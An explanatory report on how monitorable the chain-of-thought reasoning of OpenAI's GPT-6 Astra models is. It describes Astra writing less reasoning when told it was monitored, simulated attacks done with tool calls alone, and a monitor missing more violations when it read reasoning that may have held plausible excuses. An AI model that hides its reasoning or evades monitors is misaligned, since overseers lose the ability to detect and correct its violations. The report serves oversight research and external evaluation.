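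GPT-6 Astra, released that September, has much more control over its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from OpenAI's system card. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that the reasoning was being monitored. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

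OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had declined. It also reported about half as many serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Astra may behave better despite being harder to monitor, but if the system that raises the flags relies on the reasoning, part of the drop could come from that system having less reasoning to read.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that outside safety researchers also saw less of the model's reasoning in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers to report such changes.

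In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues examined possible causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better before reinforcement learning or have certain architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If they are right, monitorability could fall even if no grader ever reads the reasoning.

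Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiment with older models, reading the reasoning helped the monitor catch far more.

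OpenAI's documentation does not explain the new result or give the number of cases. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. The institute also warns that models from the same family may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, so it could not compare this monitor with another developer's.

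Outside assessors will soon be able to examine some of OpenAI's training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training. They will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.
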